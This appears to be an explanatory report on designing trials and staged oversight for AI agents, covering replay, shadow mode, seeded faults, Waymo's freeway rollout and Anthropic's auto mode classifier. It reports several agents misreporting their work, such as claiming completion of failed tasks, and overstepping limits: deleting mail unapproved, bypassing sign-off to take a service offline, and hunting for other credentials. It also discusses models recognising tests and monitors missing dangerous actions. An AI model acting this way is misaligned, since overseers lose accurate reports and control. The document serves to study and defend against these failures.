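Models' recognition of a test doesn't always reverse the result. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, close to the 53% found before the exclusion. The check couldn't remove cases in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

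None of these studies tested a person's own trial inbox. A trial inbox full of invented names and harmless newsletters may well look artificial to a model, but the effect on an email agent could be small. OpenAI also warns that a model may act carelessly because it mistakes a real environment for a toy one.

### When a small trial predicts well

Moving from a trial to real use makes little difference for some kinds of work. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper's code. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored nearly the same whether compaction came early or late. The goal stayed fixed, and the agents saved their progress in files, so they could look up most of what a summary had left out.

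An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was less robust, scoring about 0.60 on the research papers when compaction came late and 0.38 when it came early. Good results in longer sessions therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

Structure also seems to help. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved moderately over 24 months on the customer service tasks but hardly at all on the open-ended assistant tasks. They suggest that structured work gives an agent fewer new ways to go wrong, though the two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty.

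A trial also predicts real use better when its inputs resemble real ones. TokenFeed's *openai taught ai to fail in private before it fails in public* describes how OpenAI tests a new model on past conversations with real users. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the method correctly predicted whether errors would rise or fall 92% of the time. Although this test was large, its inputs came from real use, unlike those in a toy inbox.

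An agent that copies dates and totals from a supplier's invoices into a spreadsheet has most of these advantages. The goal doesn't change, the instructions can stay in a file, next month's invoices will look much like this month's, and the agent doesn't need permission to pay or delete anything. If it handles 30 varied invoices correctly, the result is a fair guide to the next 30, as long as the software stays the same.

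A trial may be a better predictor of whether the agent will finish the job than of whether it will stay within the owner's limits. In Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, summaries left out rules against cheating, but scores stayed about the same.

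## Designing a trial that predicts behaviour in real use

When a person approves an agent's actions, an error does harm only if the person lets it through. A trial should therefore measure both how often the agent fails and how often the person catches its errors.

### Two results from one trial

If an agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong and the supervisor catches a share *d* of those errors, the share of actions that go wrong uncaught is

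*p* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose one agent errs in 2% of its actions and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, while another agent errs in 1% and its supervisor catches 20%. Uncaught errors then make up 0.4% of the first agent's actions and 0.8% of the second's. Someone who tested only the agents would choose the second and get twice as many uncaught errors.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems this way on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case the agent read a patient's record, answered a question about it and stated its confidence. A rule then accepted confident answers and sent the rest to a clinician. If the rule accepts a share *c* of answers, a share *a* of those are right, and clinicians resolve a share *h* of the others correctly, the reliability of the whole system is

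*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors. The study assumed a value for *h* instead of measuring it. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating the lowest value at which the system would still pass, which an organisation can then check against its own staff.

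Asking staff how well they check is a poor way to get that figure. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Confidence was an equally poor guide in the planted-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect. Comparing different people's ratings was much less useful, so a supervisor's rating is best compared with her own usual one.

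The agent's own report is also a poor measure of its failure rate. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs by an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent ended 64 of them by claiming it had completed the task, and it never declared that it had failed. Whoever runs an inbox trial should therefore check the mailbox and count the failures themselves. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends checking what the agent did along the way, such as the files it wrote and the outside services it called.

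### Matching the operating conditions

An owner can begin by listing the conditions she expects in real use: what inputs the agent will get and from whom, how many a day, how long its sessions will run, what permissions it will have, and when and where she will review its work. The review conditions are easy to forget. In the 1993 flight simulations, people caught nearly every automation failure when monitoring was their only task, so an owner who sets aside a quiet afternoon for the trial will probably catch more errors than she would between meetings.

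The trial should include a random sample of real inputs, because an owner who chooses them herself may leave out whatever she finds unremarkable. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If 2% of her mail is contracts and medical letters, a sample of 500 messages will include only about ten. She can add more if she keeps their results separate and weights them by how common such messages are in her mail.

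Suppose she tests 400 ordinary messages and finds two errors (0.5%), then tests 100 important ones and finds ten (10%). The failure rate she should expect across her mail is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.69%

Combining the two samples without weighting would give 12 errors in 500, or 2.4%, which is more than three times too high. The separate 10% figure may help her most, since it shows which messages she should keep reading herself.

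Some rare inputs are hostile. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends having both automated tools and human testers attack the agent before it receives live inputs. An owner can do this on a small scale by adding messages with hidden commands to her test mail.

Her list will still be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. They conclude that someone also has to judge what the agent does while it is running. A well-matched trial can show an owner how much supervision the agent needs, but can't replace that supervision.

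### Copies, replay and shadow mode

There are three common ways to give an agent realistic work without letting it do damage.

| Method | What makes it realistic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of real data | The agent can act freely on real material, including deleting it | New messages, other people's replies and real stakes |
| Replay of past traffic | The agent gets requests that people really made | Whatever would have happened differently after the agent's choice |
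| Shadow mode | The agent gets live inputs as they arrive | The effects of the agent's own actions |

In shadow mode, the software records what the agent would have done but doesn't carry it out, while a person or an existing system does the real work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends replay first, then shadow mode, and only then a limited release.

Shadow mode can reveal problems in the work as well as in the agent. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for small and medium-sized companies, lists problems such as missing data, needless requests for human help and hidden correction work by employees. If a clerk has always fixed wrong order numbers without telling anyone, a trial on tidy data will not show that the agent needs to fix them too.

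*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a shadow run of Nous, a safeguard that looks for harmful actions by agents. Over more than 11 days and 30,204 calls, Nous agreed with the existing rule-based safeguard 99.47% of the time. This agreement is weak evidence that either was right, because both could have passed the same harmful action. The roughly 160 disagreements were more useful. In 157 of them, Nous flagged something that the older system had passed, and in four it blocked something legitimate. The developer of Nous reviewed a sample of the 157 and sided with Nous every time, but already knew its verdicts, a weakness that *Owner-Harm* acknowledges. An owner comparing an agent's proposals with her own decisions could avoid this problem by asking someone else to judge the disagreements without knowing which decisions were the agent's.

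Chatrath and colleagues explain that testers can apply many different review rules to the same saved runs if the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to accept it. If a person's intervention changes what the agent does next, testers have to run or simulate the agent again under each rule. An email agent that sorts messages one at a time is close to the first case. One that asks a question, waits for an answer and then acts on it belongs to the second, so replaying a saved run can't establish whether it would have waited.

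None of the three methods removes every danger. A copied inbox still contains private mail, and an agent with internet access could leak it. Shadow mode is also a poor test of the supervisor if she knows that her approvals have no effect.

### How well replay predicts real behaviour

The best evidence on prediction comes from OpenAI, which tested its own method on ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

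Replay's 92% success rate in predicting a rise or fall, mentioned earlier, covers only kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and for which OpenAI also had an older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before. The older test predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time. Across all the kinds that changed that much, with or without an older test, replay was right 84% of the time.

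Replay did less well against a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured the simple forecast. Replay was closer on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates did change substantially, and these are the cases that matter to an owner who wants to know whether an update has made her agent worse.

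Replay's worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from an older model's users. If the same holds for agents, running the trial with exactly the same software, settings and connected tools as in real use may matter more than finding a perfect sample of inputs.

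Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by using a second model to imitate tool responses in about 120,000 past coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model then compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids. Random guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence of realism, but Williams and colleagues don't report how well the simulated sessions predicted agents' later failure rates.

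Unrepresentative inputs seem to make predictions about agents especially inaccurate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the method with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The old conversations contained very little such work, just as a toy inbox contains few contracts.

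Real inputs also make a trial look less like a test. A model asked to identify tests flagged 99% to 100% of traditional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate at which it flagged replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A copy of a real inbox should also look somewhat less like a test than invented newsletters do, though nobody in these studies tried one.

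Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky cases to catch failures too rare to appear in a replay, then correcting for the oversampling, as in the weighted example above. They add that this would not help with dangers that arise only from abilities the older model lacked.

### Threat images at the airport

Measuring how well a supervisor detects failures is difficult when the agent seldom fails. Airport security has the same problem, because weapons appear in far fewer than 1% of bags. People are also worse at finding things that are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

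Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, she learns at once that it was artificial. The airport also gets each screener's detection rate. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

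These inserted images are *seeded faults*, errors planted to see whether someone catches them. They may also keep people attentive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. Other differences between the airports could explain that, and outsiders can't easily check because the system's performance data are classified.

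Becker and colleagues' own experiments provide cleaner evidence. Students searched for a target letter among similar shapes, and most displays did not contain one. The researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards whether they had missed it. In one experiment with 32 students, this raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

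When students had to look for both a T and an O but the planted displays contained only one of them, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. Eye tracking suggested that students improved by looking first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often, not by inspecting more shapes. AutoCAMS students took a similarly narrow lesson from failures in training, so an owner should plant every kind of fault she wants to get better at noticing.

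Other experiments were less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback succeeded, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers look for simulated tumours, with either two readers per image or a single reader who also saw many planted targets. With planting, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless shapes was about the same. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial, but their comparison was demanding because a single reader had to beat two.

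Planted faults also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their airport. After correcting for how they chose the images, the researchers found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

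The screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats. If they had recognised all the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, as fakes, their detection rate for the others would have been about 82%, because (88 − 34) ÷ 66 is 0.82. The real effect may be smaller, since an unrealistic image isn't always obvious. Unrealistic images could also do more harm than inflating the detection rate, because screeners who learn to look for signs of fakery may look less for weapons.

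### Planting faults in an agent's work

Researchers have used seeded faults with AI agents mainly to measure how many of the faults people catch. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study and Anthropic's testers both missed most of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a comparison from everyday work. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions involving email, travel and spending. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

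People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the agent's extra actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. People who first wrote their own standing rules blocked only about 40% of the extra actions. They mostly chose rules that told the agent to ask for approval, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions it asked about. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some people only for the standing-rules group. But the difference suggests that the share of extra actions people catch depends on how they supervise the agent as well as on who they are, so the trial should use the same approval screen as real use.

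A good planted fault is hard to design. Of those who had to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many probably thought the phone call was helpful. If a supervisor can reasonably want the planted action, her approval doesn't show that she overlooked anything. Putting a contract on a list of newsletters to delete is a better test.

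Extra actions made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw. Rare targets are harder to detect, so the participants might well have caught a smaller share of the extra actions if they had been as rare as in real use. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticise oversight research more broadly, because controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks.

None of these agent experiments tested whether regularly planting faults keeps supervisors attentive for months. The AutoCAMS sessions lasted only about two hours, and Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of targets wears off over a few dozen trials. An organisation that wants a lasting effect should probably keep planting faults at a steady rate, though the evidence for this comes from visual search experiments, not from work with agents.

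Planted proposals take time to review and may lead a supervisor to reject more good ones. Suppose she reviews 1,000 proposed deletions, one of them wrong, and a wrong deletion takes ten hours to fix. If planting raises her detection rate by eight percentage points, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, it saves an average of 0.08 × 600 minutes = 48 minutes. Reading 30 planted proposals at ten seconds each takes five minutes. If planting also makes her reject ten more good proposals, she keeps ten unwanted emails, which hardly matters, whereas ten more false alarms in breast screening would mean calling ten women back for tests.

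Annoyance is harder to measure. Staff may feel tricked, especially if a low score has consequences, and they will look for patterns, such as faults that always arrive on Monday or come from the same invented sender. Planting the faults at random times and using copies of real messages should make patterns harder to find. The software must also block a planted action when someone approves it, or the test will cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, gentler measures for teams that review agents' code, including rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates beside the defects found later.

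### Why good results shrink when programmes grow

A company that runs a successful trial with one team usually wants the same result everywhere, but economists who study social programmes have found that such results often don't carry over. In *Will It Scale*, Al Ubaydli and List (2024) call the loss a "voltage drop", because an intervention's effect tends to weaken as conditions become less ideal, much as voltage falls along a cable. In one of their examples, engineers scaled up a product without first considering how to encourage people to use its energy-saving settings.

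*The Science of Using Science* (2019), by Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, divides the problem into three parts, each with a counterpart in trials of agents: when evidence is strong enough to act on, what kind of people took part, and in what kind of situation.

A small trial can succeed by chance, and choosing the best of several makes this more likely. Suppose ten teams each give an agent 30 independent actions, and the agent's true failure rate is 5%. Each team has a 21% chance of seeing no failures, so the chance that at least one team sees none is 91% (1 − 0.785^10). If the company then expands its use of the agent because of the best result, it may be acting on luck. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing a review rule on one set of cases, freezing it, and judging it on cases they have not used. If the rule fails and they change it, they need new cases again.

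The people in a trial may also check the agent's work more carefully than later users will. Volunteers for a pilot are often interested in the tool, know that someone is watching and have time to read what it proposes. If they catch 80% of errors and the staff who get the agent later catch 40%, three times as many errors will get through (60% instead of 20%), although the agent hasn't changed. A manager can reduce this risk by choosing trial supervisors at random from everyone who will do the job.

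Hand-picked sites cause a similar problem. A department with tidy files, a standard process and a helpful IT team is convenient for a first trial, but results there are a poor guide to how an agent will perform in departments without these advantages. The company would learn more by including one or two of those departments from the start. These points about agents are inferred from research on public programmes.

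### The inbox trial, redesigned

Suppose an owner has 12,000 messages and wants an agent to propose deletions, which she will usually approve on her phone. She can test the agent and the stop control on a copy, then test herself on live mail. She fixes the numbers and pass rules given below before she begins, so that she can't end the trial just when the results look good.

She copies the whole inbox to a separate account that cannot send mail and adds a few messages with hidden commands. The agent runs the same software, model and settings she plans to use later, and it can actually delete messages. She tells it to propose deletions and wait for her approval.

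A script then runs 60 sessions, each with a fresh copy of the inbox and slightly different wording. Once a session's log records at least three compactions, the script tells the agent to carry on but approves nothing. The agent passes only if it deletes nothing in any session. In the experiment that recreated Yue's situation, the agent deleted mail in 30% of sessions. An agent with that failure rate would have about a 3% chance of completing ten sessions without deleting anything (0.7^10). If all 60 sessions are clean, the zero-failure bound puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5% per session, or slightly higher because the sessions all use copies of the same inbox. That is still too high for permanent deletion, so she would also want deleted mail to be recoverable.

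For the stop test, she has the agent delete mail in bulk from the copy while she is in another room with only her phone. She then tells it to stop in whatever words come naturally. She runs the test ten times, including several times after compaction, and the agent passes if it stops within ten deletions every time. She also practises a second way to stop it, such as withdrawing its access to the account.

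Next she connects the agent to her real inbox, where it can only propose actions. The software moves approved messages to a holding folder instead of deleting them. For 20 working days she reviews about 50 proposals a day, on her phone, at her usual times. A colleague plants 30 faulty proposals at random among them. Most would delete a copy of a message she would want to keep, and the rest are for actions she never asked for, such as forwarding a document. After each one the software tells her whether she caught it. She passes if she catches at least 27, which would put the 95% lower limit on her detection rate for faults of these kinds at 76% or more.

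To measure the agent's accuracy, a reviewer who is not in a hurry checks 628 of the agent's own proposals, chosen at random. The agent passes if no more than two are wrong, which keeps the upper limit on its error rate no higher than 1%. A test of 299 proposals with no errors allowed would give the same limit, but it would reject a good agent too often. An agent that errs once in 1,000 proposals has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 97% chance of passing the longer one.

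If both pass, at most about 0.24% of proposals (1% × 24%), or 12 in 5,000, should be wrong and go uncaught. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. Whether 12 is acceptable depends on what the messages are worth and whether she can recover them.

| Part of the trial | Pass rule | What the recommendation rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size copy with the same software | None by itself | Indirect evidence: mismatched software caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's chat replays |
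| 60 sessions with compaction | No unapproved deletion | Direct evidence that compaction can cause such deletions; the number of sessions is a statistical choice |
| Ten stop tests from the phone | Stops within ten deletions each time | Inference, mainly from Yue's account |
| Careful reading of 628 proposals | No more than two wrong | Statistics, assuming independent errors |
| 30 seeded faults to measure detection | At least 27 caught | Direct evidence that supervisors of agents can miss most planted faults |
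| Further seeded faults to maintain attention | Same detection rate | Direct evidence from visual search; inference for agents |
| Retest after updates | Same rules | Direct evidence that changing the summariser can change obedience; inference about how much to repeat |

If either fails, she can change the instructions, the settings or the way she reviews, but she then needs fresh mail and new faults for the retest. After any update to the model, the agent's software or its settings, she could repeat ten of the long sessions and the stop test, which a script can mostly run overnight. A new model or a new way of summarising would justify repeating the whole trial.

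The trial takes about eight hours of people's time, with nearly three for the daily reviews at ten seconds each and a little over five for the careful reading at 30 seconds each. That is too long for a folder of newsletters, but worthwhile for an inbox where one wrong deletion could take ten hours to fix.

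## Widening an agent's authority in stages

After an agent passes its trial, its owner still has to decide how much more to let it do, and when. In a staged deployment, she gives it more users, data or permissions gradually, and only after it passes a test at its current stage. An early mistake should then do limited harm and show what needs fixing.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, took its cars onto freeways in stages. At first a specialist sat behind the wheel while the car drove itself. Waymo then began driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix, which it announced in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). It opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, after the cars had driven millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely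 with freeways* (2025).

### What the user does at each stage

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays. It illustrates all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
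|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does her own share and can take over the agent's |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for her knowledge and preferences | Answers questions and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs consent | Supplies passwords and accepts or rejects important steps |
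| Observer | Does everything and solves its own problems | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

With each step down the table, the user makes fewer decisions and sees less of the work. An operator may notice a bad source because she is reading it herself, while an observer has to spot it in a log and decide whether it is serious enough to stop the agent. Someone who is good at approving proposals may therefore be poor at watching a log, so a company that has tested her in one role still has to test her in the other.

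Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a very capable agent can stay at a low level. At their approver level, the agent consults the user about only some actions. An agent that asks before every action has little autonomy, however many requests its user approves. They warn that approvers may stop paying attention and "rubber stamp" requests, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this to gain more freedom. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

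Keeping an agent at a low level of autonomy doesn't make it safe. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 at both low and high autonomy. The high-autonomy cases included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. In some, supervision lapsed while the system was still working as expected. The incidents show that an approval step can fail, but not how often any of these failures occur.

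### How success undermines the stages

A simple rule for promoting an agent is to require a clean record, such as 100 actions with no recorded error. But the record depends on the people who check the work. If the agent gets a share *p* of its actions wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, the recorded error rate is

*p* × *d*

Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its actions. Its reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the first month but only 20% six months later, when they have grown used to approving its actions. The recorded error rate falls from 0.8% to 0.2%, and the chance of 100 actions with no recorded error rises from 45% to 82%. The agent seems to err a quarter as often and is much more likely to be given more authority, though only the reviewers have changed. Errors found later would correct the record, but perhaps not before its authority is widened.

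Repeated attempts cause a similar problem even when reviewers miss nothing. An agent that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 actions without a failure. If its owner repeats that trial every month, the agent has a 57% chance of passing at least once in six months. An owner who retries after every failure and never reverses a promotion will eventually promote almost any agent.

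An agent can also gain authority without anyone deciding to grant it. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 Amazon assigned its Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had presumably given the engineer that access because of his or her own work and judgement.

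Standing rules can have the same effect on a smaller scale. A programmer tired of approving one test script may write a rule that lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the user's settings for other credentials, which might have worked but could have been created for a different job.

### Google's commuters

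When Google lent self-driving cars to its staff, it saw how quickly success changes a supervisor's behaviour. The trial began in the fall of 2012, when the software seemed good enough for people outside the team to use, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Volunteers drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into a lane and turned on the self-driving feature.

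The people testing Google's semi-autonomous car had to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that cameras would film them. They could take their hands off the wheel, but Google would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*.

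The volunteers said their commutes became less tiring, and one woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But one man turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Waymo later showed reporters videos of people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour (Dave, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, 2017).

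John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that the company decided to drop supervised driving a couple of days after the napping incident. The 2015 account doesn't mention the nap and describes a slower decision, in which the team spent some time considering features to keep drivers engaged and also liked the idea of helping people who can't drive. Krafcik joined in 2015, so the earlier account is closer to the events, though both come from a company explaining why its strategy was right.

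Initial scepticism apparently gave little protection against over-trust. Vanian (2016), in *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*, recounts a story from Chris Urmson, who then ran the project, about a Porsche owner who called the idea "stupid" but didn't want to give the self-driving car back after spending some time in it.

The videos show that some drivers stopped paying attention despite a warning, a signed promise, a camera and a penalty. The published accounts don't include a count of these lapses, so it's unclear how common they were. The accounts also don't compare the volunteers with people driving ordinary cars, some of whom also use their phones.

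### Should people supervise a nearly reliable system?

Krafcik concluded from the trial that improving a driver-assistance system makes people more likely to trust it too much. On this view, a developer should skip the stage where customers supervise a nearly reliable system. Tesla and Cadillac instead sold systems that need supervision. Matousek, in *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system*, quotes Mary Cummings, a Duke professor who studies how people work with such cars, calling reliance on human intervention a "red herring".

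Part of the case for skipping this stage is that drivers need time to regain control. Waymo's 2015 account cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost a third of a mile in 17 seconds.

The rest of the argument concerns the supervisor's attention. Whether it holds depends on the share of actions that are uncaught errors, *p* × (1 − *d*), where *p* is the agent's error rate and *d* is the share of errors the supervisor catches. Suppose an improved agent errs in 0.5% of its actions instead of 2%, but its supervisor now catches 40% of errors instead of 90%. Uncaught errors rise from 0.2% of actions to 0.3%, so the improved agent does more harm.

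A fourfold improvement can backfire like this only if the supervisor's miss rate more than quadruples, which is possible only if she was missing fewer than a quarter of the errors before. The testers whom Anthropic showed dangerous commands missed 86% of them. If people that inattentive stopped checking altogether, an agent that made 14% fewer errors would make up for it. Krafcik's argument is therefore strongest where people supervise well at first and then stop. Where hardly anyone reads the prompts, a better agent is still an improvement, but it is a mistake to count the prompts as protection.

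The argument for a supervised stage is that someone has to find out whether the system can work alone. Waymo skipped this stage for its customers but kept it for its own testing. It used specialists behind the wheel on freeways, and Matousek mentions backup drivers in its robotaxis in 2019.

That seems a sensible compromise, because a specialist's only job is to watch the car. Her attention still fades over a long watch, so even specialists need short shifts and regular tests. Supervision is easier to justify for an email agent than for a car, because a proposed deletion can wait without harm until the owner has time to read it.

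### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo's later experience shows that a company can expand in careful stages and still miss an important condition. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways, and the company paused freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). It updated the software, and at the end of July the cars were about to return to freeways (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

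The fix was not enough. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

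A California DMV spokesman told KQED that the driverless freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

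This happened to a company with a very good safety record. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, according to company figures in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo said the recent freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

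The record is compatible with the restriction because a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though it has put road workers in danger. People tend to count such near misses as successes. Also, most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets, since public freeway service began only in November 2025. Closures make up a small part of freeway driving.

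An overall average can also hide differences between ordinary places. The independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Either a higher Waymo crash rate or a lower human crash rate in San Francisco could explain the gap. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older mileage may come from cars that differ from those on the road now.

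Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the May incidents had already exposed the weakness, so the evidence for returning in July needed to come mainly from construction closures. Expanding in stages did limit the damage. Waymo withdrew from freeways, put specialists back behind the wheel there, and kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

### Auto mode: software that checks routine actions

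Coding agents raise the same choice between tiring supervision and none. When Anthropic developed auto mode for Claude Code, users were accepting 93% of permission prompts. To escape approval fatigue, they could switch the prompts off, which was dangerous, or run the agent in an isolated environment, which took effort to set up and blocked some legitimate work. Auto mode hands most approvals to software, which sorts the agent's actions in three steps:

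1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files within the project go ahead, because the user can review them in the project's saved history.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

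The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about actions it flags. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), the classifier should block it from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on her own computer. When blocked, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask the user.

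In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from staff's everyday work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. The quick decision alone missed 6.6% of those 52 but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in order to block about a twentieth as many harmless ones.

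The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to an owner and also the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Even a 30% miss rate would be far better than the 86% among Anthropic's human testers, though the two rates come from different commands and the testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

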